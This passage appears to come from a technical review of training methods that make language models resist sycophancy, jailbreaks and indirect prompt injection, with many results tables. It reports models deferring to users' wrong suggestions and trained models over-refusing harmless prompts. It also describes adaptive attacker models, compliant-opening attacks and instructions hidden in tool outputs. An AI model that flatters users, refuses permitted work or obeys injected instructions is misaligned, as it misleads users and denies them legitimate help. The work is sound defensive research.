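Excluding special tokens alone gave most of the improvement, so a self-teacher might gain much less. On one competition test, comparing the top tokens helped only when combined with top-p sampling. Averaged over 32 attempts, the sampled-token method scored 20.4%, while comparing the top tokens scored 17.7% without top-p sampling and 23.6% with it.

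Training collapsed quickly when the team left out the rescaling. The likely reason is that, without rescaling or a bucket, the sum over the teacher's top tokens isn't a KL divergence and can be negative. If those tokens hold 99% of the teacher's probability, the student minimizes the sum by giving them only 36% and moving the other 64% to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher.

Rescaling removes that incentive, but the loss then ignores how much probability the student gives to tokens outside the set, which matters for safety. In the three-token example with $K = 2$, the student gives 0.40 to a token outside the set. After rescaling, both models divide the probability almost equally between the first two tokens, so the loss is about 0.00005, compared with 1.175 with a bucket. If the outside token began an unsafe answer, the rescaled loss would do nothing to make it less likely. A set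 of 32 tokens is less likely to miss such a token, but there is still good reason to keep the bucket when training a defence against attacks.

Fu's team tested an unbiased alternative, but not a bucket. The alternative sums exactly over the top tokens and adds the sampled log-ratio whenever the student writes a token outside the set. It did slightly worse than the rescaled version when training used mathematics alone (38.1 and 41.2 in its two variants), and clearly worse when training also included an agent task. An unbiased estimate isn't necessarily the best one to train on, though the team warns against reading much into the exact ranking.

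### Anchor terms and stale samples

An anchor term penalizes drift on ordinary prompts. Dhouib's team gets this effect by using the clean context for half of its examples, and Chua's team did it with hard targets by mixing in ordinary instructions. Akhondzadeh and colleagues add a separate term, so the total loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{benign}}$$

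For the second term, the student answers eight harmless prompts per update, and the loss compares the student with the teacher on those prompts and responses. The two models start identical, so this term is zero at first and grows only as the student drifts from the teacher. But the team trains in rounds and uses the finished student from each round as the teacher for the next. The term therefore limits how far the model moves in one round but doesn't limit its total drift from the original model.

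When a team makes several updates on one batch of responses, the later updates use responses generated by an older version of the model. Akhondzadeh's team corrects for this with the clipped token weights described earlier. If a token's probability rises from 0.02 to 0.05, its weight is 2.5, which clipping reduces to 1.2. Clipping introduces some bias but prevents a few rare tokens from dominating the update. The team also drops a response if its average unclipped weight reaches 5.

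### Settings and costs

Dhouib et al. and Han et al. both train with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. This saves memory, and the original weights can serve as the teacher when the added matrices are switched off.

| | Dhouib and colleagues | Han and colleagues, sycophancy | Fu and colleagues, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | one stored teacher run per task | 4 from the student per prompt | 8 from the student per prompt |
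| Per-step loss | forward KL, top 256 plus bucket | sampled token | reverse KL, top 32 rescaled |
| Batch size | 16 | 16 prompts | 128 |
| Learning rate | 0.00005 | 0.000005 or 0.00005 | 0.000002 |
| Updates | 625 | about 889 | 400 |

Han's paper gives conflicting learning rates for the sycophancy runs, with the rate in the text ten times larger than the one in its table of settings. Fu's team used eight H100 GPUs and allowed responses of up to 16,384 tokens. Storing one model's full next-token distributions for a response that long would take 4.9 GB.

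On-policy training was much slower in Han's experiments, though still cheap. Three sycophancy runs took about 48 hours and $50 on a hosted training service. Six runs of ordinary fine-tuning took about 2.5 hours and $9, including the cost of generating the data. For jailbreaks, three on-policy runs took about 16 hours and three BCT runs about 20 minutes. Training nine attack models to test the jailbreak defences took longer than both sets of runs, at 45 hours.

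### When to stop

The loss can keep falling while the model gets worse. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting or Continuing?*, trained students on their own responses to mathematics problems they currently failed. Accuracy fell in all eight configurations while the KL divergence kept decreasing. The same procedure raised accuracy by 4.6 percentage points when the training problems weren't concentrated on failures. These students were being trained to do mathematics rather than to ignore part of a prompt, so the result doesn't predict that invariance training will fail. But it does rule out using the training loss alone to decide when to stop.

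The loss is harder to interpret when the student writes the responses, because each step measures it on different text. It can fall because the student has learned to match the teacher, or because the student now writes repetitive text on which the two models agree.

Most of these teams fix the amount of training in advance, often at one pass over the data. Akhondzadeh's attack term also uses only responses that a separate model judges harmful, so it falls to zero when the student stops producing them. That shows only that the current attacks no longer work, and the team generates new attacks for each round.

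It is safer to choose among saved versions of the student by testing them on held-out prompts for attack success, performance on ordinary tasks and drift. Dhouib's team made a similar choice for SecAlign++, the preference-trained defence in its comparison. The team used the version saved after 313 updates because training for 625 reduced the model's general abilities, even though the longer training also reduced attack success on one model.

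## Results on sycophancy and jailbreaks

Researchers usually test sycophancy with multiple-choice questions to which a user has added a wrong suggestion. The sycophancy rate is the share of these questions on which the model gives the suggested answer. On some of them it would have made the same mistake without the suggestion. The biased reasoning rate (BRR), which Chua and colleagues introduced with BCT, subtracts those cases:

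$$\text{BRR} = P(\text{suggested answer} \mid \text{perturbed prompt}) - P(\text{suggested answer} \mid \text{clean prompt})$$

Han and colleagues found that the untrained Qwen3-8B had a sycophancy rate of 16.5% and a BRR of 10.3%. The difference of 6.2 percentage points is how often it chose the same wrong option on the clean prompt. A model that ignored the user's suggestion would therefore still have a sycophancy rate of about 6%.

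Jailbreak success rates can't safely be compared across these papers because the researchers define success differently. Han's team uses StrongREJECT, in which a judge model scores refusals zero and rates other answers by how convincing and specific they are. They count a score of at least 0.75 out of 1 as a successful attack. Akhondzadeh and colleagues use a fine-tuned version of the judge and a threshold of 0.5. Irpan and colleagues ask Gemini whether the response fulfils the harmful request. They agreed with its verdict on 91% of 80 responses chosen to be hard to judge.

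A static attack uses prompts prepared in advance, while an adaptive attack changes its prompts based on the defended model's responses. More attempts also make an attack more likely to succeed, because a single success usually counts as breaking the defence on that request. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 40 attempts would succeed on 33% of requests, and 1,000 would succeed on nearly all of them.

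### Sycophancy

Irpan and colleagues trained five models on science and reasoning questions with a user's wrong suggestion added, then tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They compared BCT with their own method, activation consistency training (ACT), which penalises the squared distance between the model's activations on the clean and perturbed prompts. They also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model to prefer its response to the clean prompt over its response to the perturbed one. A fourth version used "stale" responses written by the much older GPT-3.5. For each method, they tested several learning rates and kept the run that best balanced resistance to suggestions with MMLU accuracy.

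The table gives sycophancy rates. The last column is a rough estimate of the rate for a model that ignores the user. It assumes that the untrained model's mistakes on clean questions are spread evenly over the three wrong options.

| | Untrained | Stale responses | DPO | ACT | BCT | Ignoring the user (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 51.1% | 38.2% | 28.0% | 36.0% | 38.3% | 13% |
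| Gemma 2 27B | 29.6% | 29.7% | 28.1% | 17.6% | 20.0% | 8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 37.9% | 36.0% | 33.9% | 26.7% | 26.0% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 32.2% | 27.0% | 27.5% | 19.9% | 20.5% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.0% | 18.6% | 27.0% | 13.3% | 10.8% | 3% |

By this estimate, BCT removed between 30% and 45% of the avoidable sycophancy. Its effect on MMLU accuracy ranged from a loss of 1.2 percentage points to a gain of 1.8. ACT did about as well on the Gemma models but made little difference to Gemini. DPO gave the best result on the smallest model but nearly doubled Gemini's sycophancy rate.

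Training on stale responses did the most damage to Gemini, the strongest model. Its MMLU accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4%, and it agreed with wrong suggestions more often than before training. This supports having the model generate its own training targets, at least when the alternative is text from a much weaker model.

Han and colleagues compared BCT with on-policy consistency training, in which the teacher scores the student's own responses. They tested three models on 2,000 MMLU questions held out from training, each paired with three different wrong suggestions.

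| | Sycophancy rate: untrained | BCT | On-policy | BRR: untrained | BCT | On-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 16.5% | 12.9% | 8.6% | 10.3% | 6.6% | 2.5% |
| Nemotron-30B | 18.8% | 12.0% | 8.9% | 13.3% | 6.6% | 3.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 10.9% | 8.7% | 6.7% | 5.6% | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| Average | 15.4% | 11.2% | 8.1% | 9.7% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

Subtracting the BRR from the sycophancy rate gives a value between 5.3% and 6.3% in every case, so training barely changed how often the models chose those wrong options on clean prompts. Almost all of the improvement came from ignoring the user. BCT reduced the BRR by 36% to 50%, which is close to the rough estimate for the Gemma and Gemini models. On-policy training reduced it by 74% to 79%. (The paper's text gives somewhat larger ranges for both methods, but these figures follow from its table of results.)

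The BRR also stayed slightly above zero, whereas it would have fallen below zero if the models had learned to avoid whatever the user suggested. But after on-policy training, the models still gave different answers to the clean and perturbed prompts on 10% to 13% of questions. Most of these differences produced no net shift towards the suggested option.

Han and colleagues selected an example in which the Qwen model was still sycophantic after BCT. A question about risk factors for lung cancer came with a wrong answer attributed to a leading expert. The BCT-trained model recalled the relevant clinical trial and worked out the right answer, but then deferred to the expert. The on-policy model gave the right answer.

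Matching internal states may reduce sycophancy further. Gautam and colleagues matched attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the others, and the hidden states of MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process each token separately. Averaged over five models, matching attention weights reduced the BRR to 1.9% of its original value and matching MLP states reduced it to 19%, both substantially better than BCT. On a separate MMLU test, ACT did best, reducing biased answers to 3% of their original level.

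These results don't show which method is better, because Irpan's team, which used different models and training set-ups, found little difference between ACT and BCT. None of the methods worked on an Anthropic sycophancy benchmark that Gautam and colleagues also tried.

### What changes inside the model

Before developing ACT, Irpan and colleagues tested whether internal states could explain sycophancy. They recorded Gemma 2 2B's activations on the clean prompt and substituted them while the model processed the perturbed prompt. The sycophancy rate fell from 51% to 14%, close to the 13% estimated for a model that ignores the user's suggestion. Substituting them at only one middle layer reduced the rate to 35%, so the suggestion must also affect the answer through other layers.

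ACT trains the model to produce the clean prompt's activations itself when given the changed prompt. In Gemma 3 4B, BCT instead increased the distance between the activations on the two prompts while making the model more likely to write the clean-prompt response. ACT reduced the distance but did little to reduce BCT's loss.

Gautam and colleagues found a similar split in the same model. They measured the average change each method made to the activations on 300 questions with suggestions. ACT, attention matching and MLP matching all shifted the activations in similar directions. BCT's change was uncorrelated with the others in the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks, and tended to point the opposite way in deeper layers.

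All four methods depended on the residual stream, the running state that each layer reads and adds to. Blocking the change in that stream at any middle layer removed almost all of the effect. For the three internal-state methods, copying one middle-layer state into the untrained model recovered 78% of the accuracy gain on questions where training had corrected a sycophantic answer. The team describes this as suggestive rather than a complete causal account.

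Two students can therefore become less sycophantic through different internal changes, and may behave differently on other tasks. Both teams used hard targets for BCT, so their results don't show which kind of change a student would learn from the teacher's full distributions.

### Jailbreaks from a fixed set

Irpan and colleagues also compared BCT with ACT on jailbreaks, including both types the models had seen in training and types they hadn't. This table shows attack success on ClearHarm, a set of harmful requests, and the share of 105 harmless but suspicious-looking prompts that each model answered.

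| | Attack success: untrained | ACT | BCT | Harmless prompts answered: untrained | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.4% | 16.9% | 2.1% | 95.2% | 93.3% | 92.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.3% | 13.5% | 3.5% | 93.3% | 95.2% | 90.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88.8% | 72.4% | 33.7% | 98.1% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 56.3% | 11.0% | 97.1% | 100% | 89.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.8% | 52.2% | 2.9% | 98.1% | 95.2% | 73.1% |

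BCT stopped far more attacks than ACT on every model, but it also reduced helpfulness. After BCT, Gemini refused about a quarter of the harmless prompts. DPO protected Gemini about as well, with 3.5% of attacks succeeding, but Gemini then answered only 63.8% of the harmless prompts. Combining ACT with BCT gave almost the same results as BCT alone.

The over-refusal probably occurs partly because the training data lacks harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The team also chose the runs with the best combined score, and some other BCT runs lost less helpfulness but provided weaker protection.

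Stale responses did less consistent damage here. Gemini trained on responses from its predecessor, 2.0 Flash, answered more harmless prompts than it did after BCT (87.5%), but more attacks succeeded (11.2%). On Gemma 3 27B, stale responses led to fewer successful attacks and more refusals than BCT. The effect may have been weaker because the stale responses came from the previous generation of models rather than from one as old as GPT-3.5. MMLU accuracy was still 0.5 to 1.6 points lower with stale responses than with BCT on all three models tested.

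BCT's large effect on jailbreaks did not appear in every study. Gautam and colleagues trained Gemma 3 27B with BCT on jailbreaks and measured an attack success rate of 51% on ClearHarm, up from 49% before training. Irpan's team had reduced the rate from 76.4% to 11.0% on the same model and dataset. Both teams trained only the attention parameters, but they used different training data. Their rates before training also differed, which suggests that they used different jailbreaks or judges.

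In the same experiment, the jailbreak training reduced the BRR to 42% of its original value even though the data contained no sycophancy prompts. But when the team used BCT to keep the model calm after repeated rejection by a user, jailbreak attack success rose from 49% to 87%. Gautam and colleagues think the model probably learned to keep engaging under pressure, which is the wrong response to a harmful request.

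Han and colleagues trained on 100 harmful requests and tested on another 100, all wrapped in role-play or similar scenarios. Before training, static attacks succeeded 32% to 38% of the time. BCT reduced the rate to 0% to 4.1%, and on-policy training reduced it to 0% to 1.1%. Both rates were too close to zero to tell from static attacks which method was better.

### Attacks that adapt to the defence

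Han's team then trained a separate attack model against each defended model, rewarding it for prompts that produced harmful answers. They used 15 of the test requests for training and 83 others for evaluation. For each request, the attacker had eight sessions of five attempts and could revise its prompt after each reply.

| | Untrained | BCT | On-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 95% | 16.9% | 0.0% |
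| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 12.0% | 1.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

These figures come from the paper's appendix and give BCT an average attack success rate of 9.6%, but the rest of the paper contradicts them. The abstract reports that BCT defends successfully 87% of the time on average, which would mean an attack success rate of 13%. The introduction gives 87% as the attack success rate itself. The results section gives an average attack success rate of 5%, with about 12% and 4% on the two Qwen models.

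The introduction seems to have confused defence success with attack success. The appendix is the most credible of the four because its percentages correspond to whole numbers of requests out of 83 (14 and 10 for BCT on the Qwen models). By its figures, on-policy training was clearly more robust on Qwen3-4B. On Qwen3-8B, the 95% confidence intervals nearly overlap (6.7% to 20.8% for BCT and 0.2% to 6.5% for on-policy training).

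Akhondzadeh and colleagues allowed attackers more attempts. They compared their method, Adversarial Self-Distillation, with Distributional Adversarial Training, the earlier defence that trains on a prescribed refusal and makes recorded harmful answers less likely. For each of 100 new harmful requests, they searched for text to add, had another model reword the request, made many random edits, tried a large stock of prewritten prompts, and sent the unchanged request 1,000 times. They counted a request as broken if any attempt succeeded.

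| | Requests broken | Safe prompts answered | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, untrained | 100% | 84.0% | 78.9% |
| Distributional Adversarial Training | 44% | 50.0% | 77.3% |
| Adversarial Self-Distillation | 14% | 31.2% | 78.2% |
| The earlier defence, then self-distillation | 1% | 35.2% | 75.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, untrained | 100% | 80.0% | 63.8% |
| Distributional Adversarial Training | 47% | 42.4% | 63.1% |
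| Adversarial Self-Distillation | 8% | 44.0% | 63.3% |

Jailbreaks succeeded far less often against Llama when it was trained with self-distillation than with the earlier defence, and it answered about as many safe prompts. Jailbreaks also succeeded less often against Qwen with self-distillation, but it refused many more safe prompts, so part of the improvement may come from refusing more prompts overall.

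Much of self-distillation's advantage comes from the attack in which another model rewords the request. With the earlier defence, this attack succeeded on 35% of requests for Qwen and 38% for Llama, compared with 3% and 0% with self-distillation. The team's version of the attack is much stronger than the one originally used to evaluate the earlier defence. On Llama, self-distillation did slightly worse than the earlier defence against random edits (3% compared with 0%) and repeated plain requests (5% compared with 0%).

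Other features of the experiment also favour self-distillation. The training included the same kinds of attack as the test, so the results show robustness to new requests but not to new kinds of attack. The team ran ten rounds of training on Llama and reported the seventh because it had the lowest share of broken requests among the fully evaluated rounds, so they chose the model using the test result itself. Each result comes from a single training run, so it is unclear how much the figures would vary between runs.

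### Refusals and lost abilities

After Adversarial Self-Distillation, Qwen's refusals of safe prompts containing words with a second, violent meaning rose from 8% to 68%, and its refusals of figurative language from 4% to 64%. Multiple-choice accuracy barely changed on both models, so those tests would not have revealed the refusals. In one response, the model called ending a Python process inappropriate and then gave the commands for doing it. Akhondzadeh and colleagues counted such a response as an indirect refusal, so the refusal rates can include useful answers.

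After one round of self-distillation, Llama answered 75.6% of safe prompts when training included the anchor term for harmless prompts, and none when it didn't. A comparison model, trained by ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's responses, answered 40.4% with a similar term in training and 1.2% without it.

The anchor limits drift only within each round, so over-refusal can still build up across rounds. Qwen answered 84% of safe prompts before the first round, 70% after one round, 26% after three, and 31% after five.

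Han and colleagues found that jailbreak training also damaged abilities unrelated to refusing. They tested performance on graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond), competition mathematics (MATH-500) and precise instruction following (IFEval).

| | Training | Science | Mathematics | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | untrained | 40.9% | 89.2% | 84.3% |
| | BCT | 39.4% | 87.6% | 45.3% |
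| | on-policy | 43.4% | 88.6% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | untrained | 57.1% | 80.8% | 84.1% |
| | BCT | 16.7% | 57.4% | 76.9% |
| | on-policy | 37.9% | 59.2% | 76.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | untrained | 62.6% | 90.6% | 74.1% |
| | BCT | 3.5% | 6.8% | 10.2% |
| | on-policy | 57.6% | 88.4% | 62.1% |

The science questions have four options, so random guessing would score 25%. After BCT, gpt-oss-20b scored 3.5%, which suggests that it had largely stopped giving usable answers. Its perfect record against the adaptive attacker is therefore weak evidence that BCT works as a defence.

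On-policy training did less damage overall, but Qwen3-8B still lost 19 points in science and 22 in mathematics, which conflicts with the "minimal capability degradation" claimed in the paper's title. In sycophancy training, which had milder effects, BCT lowered gpt-oss-20b's scores on the three tests by 15 to 35 points, while on-policy training stayed within about 7 points of the untrained model.

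For jailbreaks on gpt-oss-20b, BCT also made far more updates than on-policy training (roughly 110 compared with fewer than 20), and its learning rate was ten times higher. These differences alone could explain much of the collapse. On Qwen3-4B, on-policy training made several times as many updates as BCT and still preserved instruction following better, though again at a tenth of the learning rate.

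Han's team found less over-refusal when teaching models to mention safety facts that only the teacher's prompt contained. On new safety topics, on-policy training beat ordinary fine-tuning on two of three models and matched it on the third. The judge counts a refusal as a pass, so this score doesn't distinguish a useful warning from a refusal. On a separate test of harmless questions, which does distinguish them, two of the three on-policy models scored at least as well as before training. The third, Llama-3.1-8B, fell from 0.89 to 0.81 (1 is best).

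### After a compliant opening

Akhondzadeh and colleagues had argued that training on fixed refusals does not determine how a model continues an answer that starts by complying. To test this, they gave each defended model the first few tokens of a harmful answer and let it continue. They took these openings from the undefended models' harmful answers to 30 requests.

The Qwen results fit their argument. Both defended models almost always refused when they wrote their own openings. When given an eight-token opening, the model with the earlier defence no longer refused explicitly, but the self-distilled model still refused in a substantial share of cases. The gap narrowed as the openings grew longer.

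The result didn't carry over to Llama. After eight tokens, the self-distilled model refused explicitly in 6% of cases, and the model with the earlier defence did so in 16%. Both gave harmful answers 9% of the time. With 16 tokens, the rates of harmful answers were 13% for self-distillation and 11% for the earlier defence.

When the models failed to refuse, they usually didn't comply either. Those with the earlier defence often stopped early or repeated the same text, which is useless but not harmful. Self-distillation's advantage on Qwen is therefore mainly that the model continues more sensibly, and the test doesn't show a large advantage in preventing harm.

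Hard targets can also teach recovery if the training data includes compliant openings. Gautam and colleagues used BCT to train models on such openings, which eliminated the openings' effect on compliance across 50 attacks. The internal-state methods failed because they compare activations over the prompt, and these attacks change only the start of the response. The BCT result suggests that the choice of prefixes may matter more for recovery than whether the targets are hard or soft.

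### What the comparisons isolate

Most of these comparisons change several parts of the training at once.

| Comparison | What differs |
|---|---|
| BCT and stale responses, Irpan and colleagues | which model wrote the responses |
| BCT and on-policy training, Han and colleagues | prefixes, form of the target, KL direction, learning rate, number of updates |
| Self-distillation and the earlier defence, Akhondzadeh and colleagues | prefixes, targets, training attacks, number of rounds, harmless prompts |
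| Self-distillation and ordinary fine-tuning, Akhondzadeh and colleagues | prefixes, form of the target, KL direction |
| Self-distillation with and without the anchor, Akhondzadeh and colleagues | the anchor term |

Only the first and last rows change one main thing, and neither tests soft targets. The on-policy results show that one complete training recipe worked better than another, but they can't show the benefit of a full soft target because the method scores only sampled tokens.

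A team could isolate the effect of the target's form by keeping BCT's stored responses but training on the teacher's full distribution at each position instead of the stored token. Both versions would then use the same prefixes and, on average, the same direction of KL. The team could isolate the effect of the prefixes by training once on stored teacher responses and once on the student's own, using forward KL with full distributions both times. Akhondzadeh and colleagues say that comparisons on fixed responses are still needed to establish what causes their method's gains.

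One clue about the effect of the target's form is how training changed the probability of various refusals to harmful requests. Ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's responses made the Llama model's own most common refusals more likely, by 0.63 nats per token, and other refusals less likely, by 0.35 to 0.48. Self-distillation made all of them more likely, by 0.19 to 0.26. This is consistent with hard targets teaching particular wordings and soft targets preserving the alternatives. The difference may have other causes, though, because the fine-tuned model trained for one round and the self-distilled model for seven, and the two learned from different prefixes.

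Hong and colleagues compared full distributions with single sampled tokens, which comes closer to a controlled test, but they didn't compare soft targets with the written responses that BCT uses.

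## Results on injected instructions and reworded prompts

An indirect prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in an email, web page, tool output or other material that the model reads while working for a user. The attack succeeds if the model follows the instruction, whether or not it also does the user's task.

Tests of defended agents usually report two measures besides the attack success rate. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of attacked cases in which the agent completes the user's task. Utility under attack and attack success can add up to more than 100%, because an agent can complete both the user's task and the attacker's in one run.

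### RAISED on tool-using agents

Dhouib and colleagues train on stored runs in which the teacher solved a task. Let $q_i$ be the teacher's distribution at token $i$ of such a run, $h_i$ the clean text before that token, and $\tilde h_i$ the same text with injections added to the tool outputs. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau} \sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_i \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid h'_i)\big), \qquad h'_i \in \{h_i, \tilde h_i\},$$

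where $\tau$ is a run and $p_\theta$ is the student. The target is the same whichever text the student reads.

These are the results, in percent, for Gemma-4-12B on two agent tests. The figures for the two trained defences, SecAlign++ and RAISED, are averages over three training runs.

| | AgentDojo: benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success | AgentDyn: benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success |
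|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 84.5 | 64.0 | 39.5 | 61.7 | 55.5 | 53.4 |
| PromptGuard 2 | 84.5 | 42.9 | 16.1 | 60.0 | 34.1 | 37.9 |
| SecAlign++ | 77.3 | 74.8 | 1.1 | 45.6 | 46.2 | 1.0 |
| RAISED | 83.5 | 80.5 | 1.0 | 60.0 | 55.5 | 1.6 |

On AgentDojo, RAISED nearly eliminated successful attacks, increased utility under attack by 16.5 points and lowered benign utility by one point. Results for PromptGuard 2, a small classifier that deletes any tool output it flags, show why defenses should be measured on utility as well as attack success. It more than halved attack success on the same benchmark, but the agent lost the information in the deleted outputs and completed far fewer of the users' tasks.

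On AgentDyn, RAISED cut attack success by more than 50 percentage points but did not raise utility under attack. The undefended model's attack success and utility under attack add up to 108.9%, so it completed both the user's task and the attacker's in at least 8.9% of cases. In those cases, a defence can block the attack without raising utility, because the model was already completing the user's task.

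SecAlign++ blocked as many attacks as RAISED but lost 7 points of benign utility on AgentDojo and 16 on AgentDyn. On five other tool-use tests without attacks, Gemma averaged 56.8% undefended, 58.7% with RAISED and 59.6% with SecAlign++, so SecAlign++ didn't make it worse at using tools in general. AgentDyn includes helpful instructions from third parties, so the losses fit the failure described earlier, in which a defended agent won't act on legitimate guidance from a tool.

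On a second model, Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, RAISED reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 11.7% to 0.5%, while SecAlign++ reduced it to 4.0%. Training SecAlign++ for twice as long lowered attack success to 0.7%, but the model's score on a test of short Python programs fell from 64.6% to 13.4%. With RAISED, the model scored 66.2% on that test, close to the undefended model's 67.8%.

The case for training is weaker on Qwen3.8-27B, which already resisted most attacks. RAISED reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 5.8% to 0.9%. Spotlighting, which only wraps tool outputs in special marks and tells the model not to follow instructions inside them, also reached 0.9%, with slightly higher utility with and without attacks. But spotlighting raised Gemma's attack success to 43.9%, so it isn't a dependable substitute for training.

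Dhouib's team also checked how well the matching worked on 88 pairs of clean and attacked contexts from AgentDojo. With the injection present, the undefended Gemma's predictions differed from its own clean predictions by 0.338 nats. RAISED reduced the difference from those clean predictions to 0.011 nats, and SecAlign++ reduced it to 0.062. But in 9 of the 72 pairs where the team checked behaviour, the model trained with RAISED still began the tool call the attacker wanted, compared with 45 for the undefended model.

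All these results are for static attacks. The team also tried PISmith, which trains one language model to write injections that work on another. For most combinations of model and defence, the attacker never earned a reward during training, so it had nothing to learn from. The team rightly doesn't count these failures as evidence of robustness.

### The same data with different targets

RAISED differs from SecAlign++ in both its data and its loss. To separate their effects, Dhouib and colleagues trained Gemma in three ways on the same 5,000 tool-use runs, with the injections in the same places and the same number of updates. One version used ordinary fine-tuning on fixed responses, one used DPO (the method behind SecAlign++), and one was trained to match the teacher's distributions.

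They then measured drift on 500 general questions with no tools and no injections. They kept only questions that the original model answered correctly and removed any that might provoke a refusal. They ran each trained model on the original model's answers and compared the two models' next-token distributions at every position. The table gives the average divergence in nats per token and includes a second set of runs on 10,000 examples.

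| | Forward KL, 5,000 examples | Reverse KL, 5,000 examples | Forward KL, 10,000 examples | Reverse KL, 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.044 | 0.055 | 0.0609 | 0.0773 |
| DPO | 0.029 | 0.030 | 0.0370 | 0.0402 |
| Distribution matching | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.0016 | 0.0017 |

Distribution matching caused 44 times less drift from the original model than fine-tuning and 29 times less than DPO, measured by forward KL. The model trained with distribution matching had the same most likely token as the original model at 99.3% of positions.

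This comparison is the clearest evidence so far for soft targets themselves. The comparisons on sycophancy and jailbreaks changed not just the target but also the prefixes, the divergence or the amount of training. Here the runs and the training budget stay fixed, and the three versions differ in what the student has to reproduce.

Dhouib and colleagues don't say who wrote the fine-tuning targets, describing them only as fixed responses. They explain that fine-tuning can pull a model away from its original distribution when another source wrote its targets. If that happened here, some of the 44-fold difference comes from who wrote the targets rather than from the use of hard targets. They report no experiment that fine-tunes on the model's own successful runs, which is what BCT would do. Distribution matching also trains on almost the same quantity that the test measures, since half of RAISED's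 training examples are clean. The test does show that the match carries over from tool-use tasks to ordinary questions.

A second experiment shows how the choice of target affects utility. The first three rows use Glaive, a public dataset of tool conversations, and the last two use the tasks that Gemma generated for itself.

| | AgentDojo: benign utility | Attack success | AgentDyn: benign utility | Attack success |
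|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glaive, fine-tuning | 73.2% | 0.5% | 17.5% | 1.5% |
| Glaive, DPO | 79.1% | 1.8% | 48.6% | 2.3% |
| Glaive, distribution matching | 80.1% | 1.1% | 55.5% | 2.1% |
| Own tasks, DPO | 82.2% | 1.0% | 55.6% | 1.6% |
| Own tasks, distribution matching | 83.5% | 1.0% | 60.0% | 1.6% |

Distribution matching had the highest benign utility on both datasets. It beat DPO by about one point on AgentDojo and by 4 to 7 points on AgentDyn, where the results for the self-generated tasks varied by 2 to 3 points between runs. The paper also claims a substantial gain in robustness over DPO on AgentDyn, but the difference there is 0.2 points on Glaive, well within the variation between runs.

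The table also shows that most of RAISED's advantage over SecAlign++ in benign utility came from the self-generated training tasks, and the rest from the loss. On AgentDojo, RAISED's benign utility was 6.2 points higher. Running DPO on the self-generated tasks, instead of using SecAlign++'s own data and input format, accounted for 4.9 of those points, and changing the loss added the other 1.3. On AgentDyn, the same two changes added 10.0 and 4.4 points.

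Fine-tuning drifted the most and lost the most utility. Dhouib and colleagues call drift only a potential contributor to the loss, and the two were not proportional. Fine-tuning drifted about 1.5 times as far as DPO but lost more than three times as much benign utility on AgentDyn.

### Attackers that train against the defence

Peng and colleagues got PISmith to work on simpler tasks. They used SecOPD, their on-policy method with sampled tokens, to train Qwen3.6-27B on 19,000 single-turn text examples. The examples had the untrusted material in a separate message type.

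The main test, SEP, gives the model a user's instruction and some text containing an unrelated request. In one case, the user asked for an explanation of biodiversity, and the text told the model to append a sentence naming the season after autumn. Models using two earlier defences did both, while the model trained with SecOPD gave only the explanation.

For the adaptive test, the team trained a separate attacker against each defended model and let it try ten injections on each of 1,024 examples. A single success among the ten counted as a break. Meta-SecAlign in the table is the recipe that Dhouib's team calls SecAlign++. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that here gives each response one reward, based on whether the response follows the injection.

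| | SEP, static attacks | SEP, trained attacker | AgentDojo, static attacks | AgentDojo, utility under attack | AgentDojo, benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 99.4% | 97.9% | 26.7% | 74.0% | 92.8% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 28.9% | 94.0% | 5.5% | 90.7% | 92.8% |
| GRPO | 15.0% | 61.2% | 0.7% | 79.2% | 82.5% |
| SecOPD | 1.3% | 9.0% | 4.7% | 79.8% | 90.7% |

A trained attacker broke Meta-SecAlign almost as often as it broke the undefended model. Low success rates for static attacks, including RAISED's 1.0%, are therefore weak evidence that a model can resist an attacker trained against it. SecOPD's 9.0% is the lowest success rate for an adaptive attack in this group of papers. It might somewhat overstate the defence's strength, because an attacker that rarely succeeds during training has little to learn from, as happened in the failed PISmith runs. Peng and colleagues acknowledge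 that stronger attacks may break their model.

The SecOPD paper attributes the improvement to feedback on every token instead of one judgement per response. The comparison with GRPO can't isolate that effect, because the feedback also differs in content. GRPO's reward depends only on whether the model obeyed the injection, while SecOPD's teacher also provides feedback on how to answer the user. A model can earn GRPO's reward with a poor answer, which would explain why the GRPO-trained model's benign utility on AgentDojo fell by 10 points.

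The results on agents are less impressive. On AgentDojo, about 45 of 949 attacks succeeded against SecOPD, compared with about 52 against Meta-SecAlign. SecOPD's utility under attack was 11 points lower, which the paper's summary of its results leaves out. In AgentDojo's tasks in the messaging program Slack, attacks still succeeded 24.8% of the time, and the model completed 50.5% of attacked tasks, compared with 72.4% before training. The training data contained no tool use, so some weakness there is unsurprising.

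Average utility over seven tests without attacks was 88.1% both before and after training. However, the trained model failed 46 competition mathematics problems that the original had solved, even though its overall score on that test rose. Peng's team read the 46 responses and found a real reasoning error in only four. In 20, the final answer was corrupted or belonged to a different problem.

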